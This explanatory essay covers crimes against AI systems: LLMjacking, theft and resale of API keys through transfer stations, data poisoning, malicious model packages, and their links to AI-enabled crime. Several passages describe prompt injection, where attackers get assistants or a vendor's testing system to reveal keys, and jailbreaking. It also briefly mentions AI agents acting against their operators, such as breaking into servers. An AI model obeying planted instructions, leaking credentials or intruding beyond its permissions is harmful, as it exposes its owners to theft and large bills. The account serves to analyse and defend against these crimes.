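# Crime against AI systems and its growth alongside AI-enabled crime

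## What counts as a crime against an AI system

A crime against an AI system is one that targets an AI model, its training process, the service through which people use it or the computers that run it. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, described one it suffered. In March 2026 an attacker found an AI assistant that a software fault had exposed to the internet, asked it for the secret key it used to access a commercial model, and used up about $600,000 worth of model credits over three weeks. The model's developer had given METR the credits for free, so METR received no bill that could have alerted it to the theft.

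AI-enabled crime is the reverse case, and the more familiar one. There the offender uses AI as a tool, for instance by cloning a relative's voice for a telephone scam. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), attackers have moved from early experiments with generative models to using them on an industrial scale. One event can be both kinds of crime at once. In May 2026 attackers who seemed to want money, and perhaps access to the most advanced models, probed METR's public systems and relied heavily on AI agents to look for weaknesses. (An AI agent is a model that takes actions through tools, such as running commands, sending messages or paying.)

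### What there is to attack

*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) divides an AI system into models, data, software, run-time environment and hardware. That division suits engineers, but a list of criminal targets should also include the accounts that pay for these components and the finished assistant or agent that customers talk to, because thieves care just as much about both.

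Few organisations can afford to collect and label enough training data of their own, so they download or buy it. An attacker who alters that data can make the trained model behave as the attacker wants, which is called data poisoning. In one demonstration that Smith and Ingram reproduce, researchers added altered images to the training set, and the resulting model mistook a stop sign with a yellow square on it for a speed-limit sign. A model poisoned this way behaves normally until someone presents the trigger, in this case the yellow square. The code around the model is a more conventional target. Developers build models from shared software libraries, and malicious code in one of those libraries lets an attacker run commands on the developers' own machines. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software or files they install from a source they trust.

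A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. A thief who copies them gets everything the training produced and can use it without the owner's monitoring. Distillation is a slower method that needs no break-in, in which someone sends a model enormous numbers of prompts and trains another model on the answers. In September 2026, the technology news site Techzine summarised Google's findings that thieves had taken organisations' own models along with their prompts and research, and that campaigns to extract abilities from Google's models sometimes used more than 100 million prompts.

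Running a trained model to get an output is called inference, and for large models it takes expensive processors. Intruders who take over a server with such processors can run models at the owner's expense, read the prompts that pass through, or slow the service down. Techzine reports that a China-linked group, which Google tracks as UNC6508, runs freely downloadable models on hijacked machines because a commercial provider would monitor its prompts. Attackers don't need to break into exposed endpoints, which are model servers that anyone on the internet can reach, often without a password. Security researchers set up decoy endpoints, called honeypots, to record what attackers do.

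LLMjacking, sometimes called AI token jacking, is the use of someone else's paid or self-hosted large language model (LLM) without permission. An LLM is a model trained on text that answers prompts, writes code and can operate other software. Most customers use one through a provider that charges by the token, a small piece of text. Their programs identify themselves with an API key, a secret string that lets a program use a paid service and charges the use to the key's owner, so anyone who copies the key can spend the owner's money. A startup of three developers in Mexico that normally paid Google about $180 a month found charges of $82,314 for two days in February 2026, according to Techzine's *Misused Gemini API key results in sky high AI costs for startup*. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reported cases in which the fraudulent charges passed $100,000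 in a single day. The offender can use the access or sell it, for example through a transfer station, an unofficial reseller that passes customers' prompts to a commercial model through a pool of accounts or keys, some of them stolen.

A deployed assistant can be worth attacking for the access its owner gives it, even if its weights are public and its server is secure. If it can query a database or run programs, so can an attacker who controls its instructions. The usual method is prompt injection, planting text in what a model reads so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. Smith and Ingram cite a flaw in Microsoft 365's Copilot that could leak data through the documents the assistant consulted. The attacker in METR's case simply asked the agent for its key.

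### Crime with AI, against AI and by AI

*Artificial intelligence and crime* (Hayward and Maas, 2021; republished in Portuguese as *Inteligência Artificial e Crime*, 2026), a primer for criminologists, divides the field into crimes with AI, where AI is the tool, crimes against AI, where it is the target, and crimes by AI, where it is the intermediary between the offender and the offence. In a footnote, Hayward and Maas mention a hypothetical further category in which the AI itself is the wronged party, a "person" with rights, but set it aside because it would depend on the law giving AI that status. The word "against" is therefore slightly misleading, since the victims of the crimes that do occur are the people and organisations that pay for the tokens, own the weights or rely on the answers.

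Seen from late 2026, surprisingly few of the examples in the "against" category were crimes. Twitter users did feed Microsoft's chatbot Tay so much far-right material that it was posting racist messages within about a day. Nearly all the other examples are laboratory demonstrations, such as the 3D-printed turtle that an image classifier took for a rifle, though some are protests, such as the T-shirt that hides its wearer from surveillance software. One experiment, by Google researchers in 2018, anticipated LLMjacking on a small scale by showing that an attacker could trick an image-recognition network into doing free computation. The category does not include stolen keys or stolen model weights.

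They are also missing from Panattoni's scheme in *The Challenges For Criminal Law in Facing The Passage From Technological Automation*, a research poster from the University of Verona. Her "abuses against AI" are cases where the AI system is the "object" of the crime, which is close to the definition above, but her examples are abusing smart assistants and tricking image-recognition systems. Both schemes treat attacks on AI mainly as attempts to fool it. Smith and Ingram argue that if an attacker can get in, conventional hacking of the AI part of a system is often more practical than the mathematical tricks that fill the academic literature, and the bills of 2026 support this.

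In *Artificial Intelligence Crime* (2019), King, Aggarwal and colleagues had no category for attacks on AI. They searched for research on crimes that were plausible with existing technology, needed AI as an essential factor and were punishable under domestic law. They sorted the results by offence, following the chapters of a handbook for English criminal lawyers. The bot Tay appears under harassment because some of its messages went to a feminist activist. That placement is defensible, but it covers only the harm the bot did, not the attack on it. A 2022 article with the same main title separates malicious "abuse" of AI from malicious "use", but its "abuse" category is wider than attacks on AI because it includes algorithmic trading and unintended outcomes as well as attacks on a model's integrity.

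The terms themselves can mislead. In *The New Actor*, Tong (2025) uses "AI-enabled crimes" for offences that an AI commits without human direction, which is nearly the opposite of the ordinary meaning. In *AI crime*, an essay for the United Nations crime research institute UNICRI, Maras adopts three older categories of computer crime from the criminologist David Wall and adds a fourth.

| Scheme | AI as the tool | AI as the target | AI as the one that acts |
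|---|---|---|---|
| King and colleagues | AI-Crime | no category | inside AI-Crime |
| Hayward and Maas | crimes with AI | crimes against AI | crimes by AI |
| Panattoni | malicious uses of AI | abuses against AI | AI crimes in a strict sense |
| Tong | AI-facilitated crimes | AI-targeted crimes | AI-enabled crimes |
| Maras | crimes against, using and in the machine | one sentence under "crimes against the machine" | crimes by the machine |

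In Maras's scheme, "crimes against the machine" are offences against the confidentiality, integrity and availability of computer systems and data in general. AI appears in this category mostly as a tool, for example when a criminal uses it to write malware. Poisoning an AI system's training data and feeding it malicious inputs also belong to the category, but they have no separate heading.

A police force that adopted the scheme would have trouble counting crimes against AI systems. A gang that writes malware with a chatbot and a gang that poisons a bank's fraud-detection model would each add one to the same total, which could double even if attacks on AI systems did not increase. A thief who finds an API key by hand and sells it might be left out of the AI figures because no AI helped with the theft. Maras acknowledges that no standard categories exist anywhere yet, which is one reason the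 rise is so hard to measure.

Crime by AI raises different questions, mostly about who is responsible. The standard example in Hayward and Maas is a shopping bot that bought illegal drugs after a group of artists released it on the dark web in 2015. Tong wrote in 2025 that AI crime without human direction was confined to the laboratory, but by September 2026 the president of METR, Chris Painter, was giving the US Senate written testimony on AI agent incidents, including one involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. If an agent breaks into an AI company's servers, the event belongs under both "by" and "against", because the first label describes the intruder and the second describes the target.

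### Three borderline cases

A crime counts as one against an AI system only if the offender takes, misuses, alters or deceives the AI component. This rule settles most doubtful cases. It excludes crimes where the victim merely owns some AI or the bait merely mentions it.

Take a stolen cloud password that happens to unlock a model. Sysdig, a cloud security company, traced an intruder who found working login details in publicly readable storage, moved through 19 identities in the victim's Amazon cloud, ran the AI models available there and started up machines with graphics processors in order to train a model. The theft of the login details was ordinary cloud crime. Running the hosted models was LLMjacking, and it counts. The training machines fall just outside on a strict reading, because the intruder rented fresh hardware at the victim's expense and touched no model or training run of the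 victim's. Had the same person merely copied a customer database and left, nothing in the case would count, even though the password would have opened the models too. (The intruder also used AI to scout the network and write malicious code, so this was AI-enabled crime from the start.)

TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000* describes attackers who stole both AI keys and general cloud credentials from a hosting firm's customers. By the same test, the roughly $740,000 of unauthorised AI use counts as crime against an AI system, but any other access gained with the cloud credentials does not. Tong's article uses a much broader category. Its evidence for "AI-targeted crimes" includes a 78% rise in publicly reported data compromises in the United States in 2023, a figure that covers all kinds of breaches.

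Writers disagree most about jailbreaking, which means talking a chatbot into an answer that its maker has forbidden. Tong files it under attacks on AI, and Smith and Ingram list it among the attacks on LLMs. Maras puts it under crimes using the machine, because fraudsters do it to get scam scripts and fake websites. The user deceives the model, so the act passes the first part of the test, but often there is no crime, or at least none against anyone connected with the model. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot out of curiosity may have broken the terms of service, though the legal position may depend on the statute. If the answer is used in a scam, the crime is an AI-enabled fraud against the person who lost the money. Jailbreaking becomes a crime against an AI system when the deception itself harms the operator or the system's users, as it would if a stranger talked a company's assistant into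 giving up customer records. This is a judgement call. Counting every jailbreak would be simpler, but the total would then include people who were only curious.

A fake "AI app" is easier to classify. A criminal advertises a new image generator, and the victim installs a program that steals passwords. This is malware rather than a crime against an AI system, because no model is involved. The criminal exploits public interest in AI, but the crime would work the same way with a fake video player.

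Malicious model files resemble the fake image generator, but they count as crimes against AI systems. Smith and Ingram report that in early 2024 researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, in a file format that can run an attacker's code when a developer loads the model. They also describe a case from late 2022 in which an attacker uploaded a package called "torchtriton" to Python's public package index. It had the same name as a genuine component of PyTorch, one of the main toolkits for building AI, and the standard installer preferred the public copy. The counterfeit collected usernames, system settings and files from the developer's home directory. This case counts because the attacker replaced a working part of the software developers use to build AI systems, which the fake image generator did not do. A purist might still exclude it because the attacker took the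 kind of data that ordinary malware steals.

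## Why AI-enabled crime increases attacks on AI systems

A thief who has broken into a developer's computer will bother with its AI keys only if they are worth something. The economist Gary Becker, in *Crime and Punishment* (1968, reprinted 1974), assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. On this view criminals have much the same motives as anyone else, and only their costs and benefits differ. For a single attack, the idea comes down to a short test. The attack pays when

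p·V − c − q·L > 0

where p is the chance of success, V the value of what the attacker takes, c the cost of trying, q the chance of punishment and L the loss if punished. The cost c includes whatever the attacker could have earned by doing something else.

Becker's formula is more general. In the notation used here, it gives the expected utility of an offence as q·U(Y − L) + (1 − q)·U(Y), where Y is the income from the offence and U measures how much the offender values money. For an offender who values every dollar equally, this reduces to Y − q·L, and substituting p·V − c for Y gives the test above.

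The table uses invented numbers to apply the test to an attempt to steal an API key. One attempt in 20 succeeds, a working key is worth $2,000 to the thief, and an attempt costs $120 in time and tools. The chance of punishment is 1 in 200, and punishment would cost the thief $20,000.

| Situation | p·V | c | q·L | Average result per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $100 | $120 | $100 | −$120 |
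| AI tools halve the cost | $100 | $60 | $100 | −$60 |
| A resale market doubles the value | $200 | $120 | $100 | −$20 |
| Both | $200 | $60 | $100 | +$40 |

Neither change alone makes the theft worthwhile, but together they do, and a thief who can automate the work then has a reason to try thousands of times. It makes little sense to ask what share of the thefts each change caused, because none would happen without both. This complicates the link between AI-enabled crime and attacks on AI systems, since AI-enabled crime may account for the cheaper attacks while customers who commit no other crime account for much of the resale market.

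Becker's test concerns the offender's decision. Routine activity theory, which the sociologists Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson proposed in 1979, puts more weight on opportunity. It holds that a crime needs a motivated offender and a suitable target in the same place at the same time, without a capable guardian. Cohen and Felson used this to explain why crime rose in the United States after the Second World War although living standards were improving. People spent more time away from home, which left houses empty, and the goods inside had become lighter and more valuable. Burglary could therefore increase even if no more people were inclined to burgle. Attacks on AI systems could increase in the same way, and most of the disagreement about causes is over whether offenders or targets have changed.

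### Access in someone else's name

Criminals who let AI agents do their work run AI models heavily. The *AI Security Report 2026* from Check Point Research, the research arm of a security company, describes a single operator who broke into nine Mexican government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. Over 34 sessions, AI tools turned the operator's 1,088 typed instructions into 5,317 commands. Paying for that much use through an account in the criminal's own name leaves a trail, and the account can be shut down. If the criminal uses a stolen key instead, the use is billed to an account in the key owner's name.

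Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) provides the best evidence that criminals steal keys for this purpose. It covers misuse of the company's Claude models that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and demands money not to publish it, took AI keys from several of the organisations they broke into. They used one of those keys to run their own attacks for about three weeks. In that time they broke into a French retail chain, probed an online identity service and continued building a shop for stolen payment cards. A French-speaking political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. This person wrote a scanner that searched public software packages for keys and checked which ones worked, then rotated among the working keys so that the traffic blended in with the rightful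 owners' traffic. In one theft, the hacker took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions.

A stolen key lowers the test's q for the crimes the thief commits with it, which may be worth more to the thief than the free tokens. Becker cited estimates showing that people who committed serious crimes in the United States usually responded more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment. The comparison is loose because those estimates covered felonies such as robbery and car theft in the 1960s.

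One of Anthropic's cases describes a Russian-speaking gang that moved from attacking hotel booking and financial technology platforms to attacking AI companies. It had tried to make between $1.5 million and $2.5 million from one earlier victim's data. The gang then planted instructions in the automated system that an AI vendor used for testing, which made the system reveal the vendor's keys for several commercial models. The gang's tools automatically switched to those keys and continued attacking the vendor and other targets. The gang attacked about thirty AI companies from the same infrastructure in roughly four days, repeating one successful method with small changes. It tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed.

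Here AI-enabled crime and crime against AI reinforce each other, because criminals use stolen keys to run the AI that searches for more. This pattern can spread to criminals who don't steal keys themselves. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security firm Bitsight found stolen keys powering an autonomous hacking tool on sale in criminal forums.

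These cases show that the direct link exists, but they can't be used to estimate its size. Anthropic chose them because they were notable rather than typical, and it sees attackers only when they use its models.

### Why criminals don't just run free models

Anyone can download a capable model and run it without a provider charging or monitoring them. If criminals did that routinely, they would have little use for stolen API keys, and the direct link between AI-enabled crime and attacks on AI systems would be weak.

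Criminals mostly use commercial models, through ordinary or stolen accounts, rather than hosting their own, according to Check Point Research. Self-hosting is an increasingly popular topic on criminal forums, but it "stays more aspirational than practical". Attackers who tried it said that the models performed worse and made more mistakes, and that making them usable required expensive hardware and further training. Most went back to the mainstream services despite the risk of being caught. Chatbots built for crime have done even worse. Customers found them technically weak, and someone then breached the best known, WormGPT, and exposed the payment details of more than 19,000 users.

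Check Point's main example is The Gentlemen, a ransomware group that had published the names of more than 330 victims by May 2026. Its members discussed running their own model on stolen data but admitted they didn't know how. They preferred Chinese commercial services, which they found less restricted. However, one member recommended a version of Qwen, a Chinese model, with "all barriers removed", which sounds like a modified copy of a downloadable model. If so, somebody was hosting it, even if the group wasn't, and the commercial and self-hosted routes overlap more than Check Point's summary suggests.

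The example also weakens the case for a direct link because a gang that is content with a cheap, permissive service, or that can open throwaway accounts, has no need to steal access to a strict one. Google Threat Intelligence Group observed a China-linked group testing a script that registers premium accounts, gets past the phone check and cancels immediately, and another group pooling Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts behind a single relay. Abusing free trials cheats the provider, so it is arguably a minor crime against an AI service, but it doesn't leave a customer with a $100,000 bill.

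So the reply to the objection holds for now, but it rests on what criminals found difficult over a single year, and running a model at home is the kind of task that gets easier. Criminals who run free models also still need processors. The China-linked group mentioned earlier uses downloadable models, so it didn't need stolen keys, but it runs them on hijacked machines. If self-hosting catches on, some of the demand for stolen keys will probably shift to stolen computing power.

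### Cheaper attacks on AI software

In the last quarter of 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group saw attackers use AI to get more done in reconnaissance, deception and malware writing, which means that c in the test was falling. In May 2026, the group reported the first zero-day exploit (an attack on a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about) that it believed criminals had developed with AI. The exploit let an attacker who already had a valid password skip the second login step in a popular administration tool. Google's analysts inferred the use of AI from the script's tidy, textbook-like style and invented severity score.

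The administration tool was not AI software, however. AI makes software in general easier to attack, which alone would increase attacks on AI systems only in proportion to attacks on other software. AI systems would be attacked disproportionately only if they were easier to break into than other software or more rewarding to attack.

There is some reason to think AI systems are easier to attack than other software, at least through the components around the models. Google found that attackers had made no breakthrough against the core security of the leading models and were targeting the libraries, connectors and add-ons around them. Morris's *Security in 2026* summarises research on more than 30,000 "skills", small extensions that give agents new abilities, and reports that over a quarter had at least one vulnerability. That proportion is high, but we would need the same figure for browser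 extensions or website plug-ins to tell whether AI software is unusually weak.

The evidence is better for the search for keys. Check Point Research describes a campaign called Bissa Scanner that collected login details for several AI providers from more than 30,000 configuration files that developers had accidentally exposed online. Its operator used AI coding tools to understand the scanner's code, improve the collection process and pick out the most valuable access. One of the ShinyHunters affiliates in Anthropic's report downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for secrets left in the code. Such searches don't require AI, but AI reduces the work that follows, when the thief has to make sense of an unfamiliar system and decide what to do with a key to it. Anthropic argues that the difficulty of understanding obscure set-ups used to give their owners some protection, but no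 longer does.

Defenders have the same tools as attackers. Check Point notes that Anthropic's Mythos model found more than 10,000 serious flaws in major operating systems and browsers in its first month of work. AI may therefore lower p against organisations that install fixes quickly and raise it against those that don't, which are likely to include small firms with an unmaintained AI prototype.

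### A way into everything else

Giving AI assistants access to company systems raises V, because an intruder who takes over an assistant, or the software that connects it to those systems, may get much more than free model use. In *LLMjacking*, Morin (2026) singles out the servers that link models to internal systems. She also warns that a buyer of stolen AI access may have plans for the victim's network that the thief did not.

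The incident that best supports this is the compromise of LiteLLM, a widely used gateway that gives developers access to many models. In March 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP claimed responsibility for compromising it and several other projects. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, TeamPCP planted a program that stole cloud keys and other credentials, then made money from them through partnerships with ransomware and extortion gangs. Google adds that intruders could use a company's own models to find and collect its sensitive information, though it does not report having seen this.

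AI adoption is the main cause here. A ransomware gang that had never used a chatbot would be just as interested in a gateway full of credentials. TeamPCP also targeted Trivy, a security scanner unrelated to language models, which suggests that the group was looking for software with access to secrets rather than AI software in particular.

### High prices, regional bans and bargain hunters

Transfer stations, which resell access to AI models, have spread because the strongest models are expensive and aren't offered everywhere, according to Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Many advertise on Chinese-language marketplaces such as Taobao. Resellers can't profit by buying tokens at full price and selling them at a discount, so many use stolen credentials. In some cases Unit 42 investigated, a transfer station was using a key within minutes of its owner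 accidentally exposing it.

Cheap tokens come from throwaway accounts as well as theft, and the customers often commit no other crimes. Unit 42 says that many are developers looking for inexpensive access. This is probably the strongest objection to the idea that AI-enabled crime drives attacks on AI. If the typical buyer of stolen tokens is an ordinary developer, the thefts would continue even if fraudsters and hackers stopped using AI.

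The objection is right about where much of the demand comes from, but these developers support a market that attackers also use. Anthropic reports that brokers sell stolen keys to both resellers and attackers. Morin says that compromising AI infrastructure "no longer requires any technical skill because now it can simply be bought". Developers looking for cheap access therefore help fund a supply chain that makes AI-enabled crime cheaper. Here, crime against AI systems leads to AI-enabled crime, the reverse of what this section's title implies.

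Some of the customers also become victims. Anthropic's report describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold cheap access to Claude but sent customers' prompts to a different model. The software that customers installed also stole their real Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers.

### Deployment ahead of security

Companies have adopted AI systems faster than they have learned to protect them. Morris cites a survey in Cisco's *State of AI Security 2026* in which 83% of organisations planned to use AI agents but only 29% said they were ready to run them securely. Some of those with plans may be waiting until they are ready, so the gap is less alarming than it looks. Check Point Research reports that the average organisation already runs ten AI applications a month, many without formal approval. Cisco, Check Point and Palo Alto Networks all sell security products,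 so they benefit if the gap looks wide.

Billing practices are better evidence of a missing guardian. Unit 42 points out that many providers don't limit how many tokens an account can use, to avoid interrupting customers' work, and send the bill at the end of a cycle. A thief can therefore run up large charges for weeks before anyone checks. Such an account resembles Cohen and Felson's empty house with a new television in it, and a thief doesn't need to use AI to profit from it.

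Adoption is also the main rival explanation for the whole pattern. If the number of companies with AI keys doubles and each key is as likely to be stolen as before, thefts double. Criminals are taking up AI for the same reasons as everyone else, so AI-enabled crime goes up too. The two would rise together even if neither affected the other. The victims that Sugue lists were in financial services, retail, technology and transportation, across North America, South America and Asia Pacific, which suggests that thieves go wherever there are keys. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) likewise starts its explanation of account theft with the soaring demand for AI in general.

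Of the five proposed causes, only the need for anonymous access and the cheaper attacks are direct effects of AI-enabled crime. AI adoption puts valuable credentials inside AI systems and leaves them poorly protected. The resale market exists mainly because of prices and regional bans, though criminals also buy from it. The published cases suggest that adoption has more influence on how many AI systems are attacked, while AI-enabled crime has more influence on what attackers do with the access. This judgement is based on a few dozen incidents and could easily be wrong.

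### What a strong direct link would look like

A rise in the total number of stolen API keys wouldn't show that AI-enabled crime is driving the thefts, since wider adoption of AI would raise the total anyway. If AI-enabled crime were a strong cause, thefts should rise faster than the number of keys in use, making each key more likely to be stolen. Measuring this requires counts of both thefts and keys. Police figures, which have no standard category for attacks on AI, provide neither, but providers could estimate both from their own records.

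Providers could also look at what thieves and their customers do with stolen keys. If the link is strong, scams, intrusions and malware should make up a large share of the use. Unit 42's remark about developers suggests that this may not be true at transfer stations. Anthropic was looking for misuse, so its cases almost necessarily involve criminals.

Developers buy from resellers because it is cheap or because their region is excluded. Criminals also want an account in someone else's name, and should be willing to pay for that without any discount. If a provider cut its prices sharply and opened its service to excluded regions, the resale market would mostly survive if its buyers were criminals, but would shrink if they were developers.

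Criminals who lose their accounts need replacements, so thefts of API keys should increase soon after a provider bans a large batch of abusive users or tightens its identity checks. The increase should be largest for models that criminals can't easily replace with a permissive or downloadable one. If a much better free model comes out and thefts don't fall, the thieves are probably stealing keys to sell rather than use.

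Finally, if the link is strong, intruders who use AI should take AI keys more often than intruders who don't, when both break into similar organisations. AI accounts were the most common kind of credential in the Bissa Scanner haul, which is consistent with a strong link. But the same pattern would appear if AI keys had simply become the credential developers most often leave in exposed configuration files.

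## Theft and resale of paid model access

Researchers at Sysdig coined the word "LLMjacking" in May 2024, after catching intruders using stolen cloud credentials to reach a victim's language models. They modelled it on "cryptojacking", in which an intruder mines cryptocurrency on somebody else's computers. The intruders had a script that could test credentials for ten AI services. Sysdig also found a reverse proxy, a server that passes many people's requests through accounts they never see, and took it as a sign that someone was selling access.

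According to Morin, a strategist at Sysdig, the thieves began targeting the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 within days of its release, and went from using models a victim had already switched on to trying to switch on others. By early 2026 researchers had traced a marketplace that sold hijacked access over Telegram and Discord. Pillar Security reports that it charged 40 to 60% less than the official price, though much of the access came from exposed endpoints, which can be used without a stolen key.

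Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published on 2 November, draws on incidents that Google's response firm Mandiant handled that year, including the thefts mentioned earlier that cost more than $100,000 in a single day. The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) reports that the total cost at some organisations reached $1 million before anyone cut off the thieves' access.

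### How a key gets out

A program needs its API key every time it calls a model, so developers often write the key into the code or a file beside it, and expose it if they publish the code. Cabra's *LLMjacking in the Wild* describes an experiment in which researchers at the security company Entro posted working Amazon cloud keys on the code-sharing site GitHub, the text-sharing site Pastebin and programming forums on Reddit. On average, someone first tried a key 17 minutes after it was posted, and the fastest attempt came after 9 minutes. Most attempts came from scripts, but some came through an ordinary web browser, which suggests that a person had taken over from the script.

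CyberDesserts' *What happens to AWS credentials exposed on AI infrastructure* (2026) recorded six separate operators taking decoy Amazon keys from a server set up to look like part of an AI system, over five days in May 2026. Each operator tested the keys between 30 and 105 seconds after taking them. Six cases are a very small sample, but the operators used different tools and all worked this quickly, so an owner who hopes to notice a leak and cancel the key by hand will probably be too late.

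In most of Google's cases, the thief started with a cloud credential rather than a model key. A cloud credential identifies a person or program to a cloud provider, and it may give access to storage and databases as well as models. Unit 42 adds that criminals collect developers' accounts through phishing and password-stealing malware, and that brokers sell those accounts on dark web marketplaces. Malicious software packages have become another large source of stolen credentials.

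A group that Google tracks as UNC6993 gained access to AI models in two ways. It broke into a cloud system through a misconfigured key for a service account, the kind of account that programs use, and reached a model from there. It also ran a fake portal for applying to join a group of LLM users. The Hacker News explains that the page sent visitors to the genuine AI service and got them to copy data from it and paste it into the portal. The data contained an active access token, which shows a website that a user has already logged in, so UNC6993 could use the account without the password or the second login step. Visitors who knew not to type a password into an unfamiliar site could still be fooled, because the portal never asked for one.

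### From a stolen key to an open account

Stolen keys vary widely in value, so thieves check them before using or selling them. One thief in Entro's experiment began by asking Amazon how much the account had been spending. Another made nine requests to find out which models were available. The thieves tried to generate text only after such checks, and their hundreds of attempts failed because Entro had set the permissions to prevent it.

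Researchers at the monitoring company Datadog also found in 2026 that the tools they studied sent prompts of only a few tokens to see whether a model would answer, according to a summary by O RLY CYBER (2026). Some of the tools looked up how much credit the account had. Small prompts keep the account's usage looking normal, though they don't save the thief money, since the owner pays. In *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills*, Markovic (2026) reports that one group in Google's investigation tested keys from GitHub with requests too small to set off the victim's alerts.

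A stolen key may work but have a spending limit or lack access to the models that buyers want. A thief with access to a senior developer's account can fix both problems. According to Unit 42, the thief can create new keys, enable models, remove billing limits, and disable the alerts and logs that would have warned the owner.

The security company CrowdStrike (2026) investigated an attack in May 2026 that went through most of these steps. According to Business Standard's (2026) account, the attacker had a long-term key to a cloud account but found that it did not give access to the AI models. The attacker then obtained temporary credentials, raised the account's permissions and completed the remaining requirements in the administrator's console. One requirement, according to SiliconANGLE, was a form asking how the customer intended to use the models. Such a form may deter some legitimate customers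 from misuse, but a thief with administrator access can fill it in. The attacker then sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, or about 1,700 a second, before the provider's rate limits slowed them.

Unauthorized model use may be only the visible part of a break-in. Intruders in Google's cases also copied private code, searched access logs and queried databases for more credentials, and some created new credentials with higher privileges. If a company responds to a huge AI bill by cancelling one key, the intruder could still have access through several others.

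### How a transfer station works

Google's researchers noticed a division of labour between groups that break into companies and groups that run what the researchers call LLM Mixers. These are transfer stations that collect stolen access and resell it to subscribers.

A customer of a transfer station pays the operator, who issues them a key. The customer enters this key in an ordinary AI program and replaces the official provider's address with the station's. When a prompt arrives, the station's software checks the customer's balance, chooses a provider key from its pool and forwards the prompt. It then returns the answer and deducts the cost from the balance. If one provider key stops working, the software can try another. The customer never sees the provider keys, and the requests appear to the provider to come from the keys' owners.

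None of this requires much skill, because the software is free. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Real Money, Fake Models* that 11 of the 17 unofficial resellers they studied ran on open-source programs, mainly One API and its offshoot New API. These programs are legal and have honest uses, such as managing access to several models through a single server of one's own. Unit 42 traced large numbers of malicious requests in its own cases to servers running New API. In one of Google's cases, the attacker registered a web address resembling that of one of the victim's internal servers and passed the resold traffic through it, so anyone skimming the logs could have mistaken the traffic for the company's own.

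Some customers buy credits, which Unit 42 says they can do anonymously. Others pay an individual seller through Alipay or WeChat, and the marketplace that Morin describes took PayPal and cryptocurrency. One Mixer in Google's investigation offers an unlimited plan for about $60 a month, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. Its Telegram channel has announced several outages. Google thinks these probably happened when victims discovered the theft and cancelled their keys.

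Google's investigators also identified someone supplying the Mixer with stolen keys. Google believes the service can make a profit at such a low price only with stolen keys, but the price is much weaker evidence, because an operator could also keep costs down by pooling throwaway trial accounts or supplying a cheaper model than the one advertised, and many subscribers to an "unlimited" plan may hardly use it.

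### What a million dollars of stolen use is worth

That supplier made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in less than eight hours and left one victim with nearly $1 million in charges. Dividing one figure by the other gives

$1,000,000 ÷ 500,000 calls = $2 a call

as an upper estimate, since the true charge was a little lower and the true number of calls a little higher. The victim was losing roughly $125,000 an hour.

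Two dollars is a lot for one call. OpenAI's official price for GPT-5 in Zhang and colleagues' study was $10 per million output tokens, so $2 would have paid for 200,000 tokens, about as much text as a long novel. The calls probably went to more expensive models or included very long inputs, as when a coding agent sends its whole working history with every step. By contrast, Unit 42 says that transfer stations in general can generate tens of millions of calls a day and hundreds of thousands of dollars in fees, or roughly a cent a call. Because the cost per call varies so much, counting stolen calls is a poor way to estimate losses.

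The criminals earned nothing like $1 million from this theft unless they had an enormous number of customers. At $60 a month,

$1,000,000 ÷ $60 ≈ 16,700

so the Mixer would need about 16,700 monthly subscriptions to take in what this one victim lost in a working day. A Mixer with 2,000 subscribers would take in $120,000 a month, and at the victim's rate of loss its customers would use up that much in about an hour. The operator has little reason to stop them, because someone else is paying for the tokens. In the test from the previous section, V is what the thief can sell the access for, and it can be a small fraction of the victim's bill. This is bad news for anyone hoping that the thefts will stay in proportion to what buyers are willing to spend.

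Unit 42 also reports a loss of nearly $1 million, which began with a small mistake, the kind of accidental leak described in the previous section. A transfer station was using the key within minutes. Google's case shows how quickly a large supplier can spend. Incident responders keep their clients anonymous, so the two companies could conceivably be describing the same theft, and their losses shouldn't be added together.

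Owners often learn of a theft from the bill, or from a sudden peak on a usage chart if someone is watching it. Auth0, which sells login software, points out that thieves often use a stolen key in ways that resemble legitimate use, so an owner has to know what normal use looks like to spot anything abnormal. That is easy for a firm that spends a steady $180 a month, but much harder for a company that is rolling out AI agents, where usage may double in a month for good reasons.

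### Whether customers get the model they pay for

In a study published in March 2026, Zhang and colleagues started with papers accepted at two leading AI conferences in 2024. They found 92 projects whose published code called a commercial language model, and 21 of those sent at least one request through an unofficial reseller. They then searched GitHub for the resellers' web addresses, and for any new ones that turned up, and identified 17 resellers used in 187 research papers. Most of the researchers who used them worked at institutions in places such as China, where some of the official services are unavailable. This supports the view that many buyers are not criminals, although a sample of academic papers was unlikely to include fraudsters.

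The researchers then bought access from three of the resellers and tested eight models at each. They used a fingerprinting method, which sends a model chosen questions and compares its answers with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 tests (46%), the answers matched a different model from the one advertised. In another three, the method identified the advertised model, but the answers were unusually far from the official ones. The method was right 96% of the time on servers whose models the researchers knew, so errors in the test are unlikely to explain most of the 11 mismatches.

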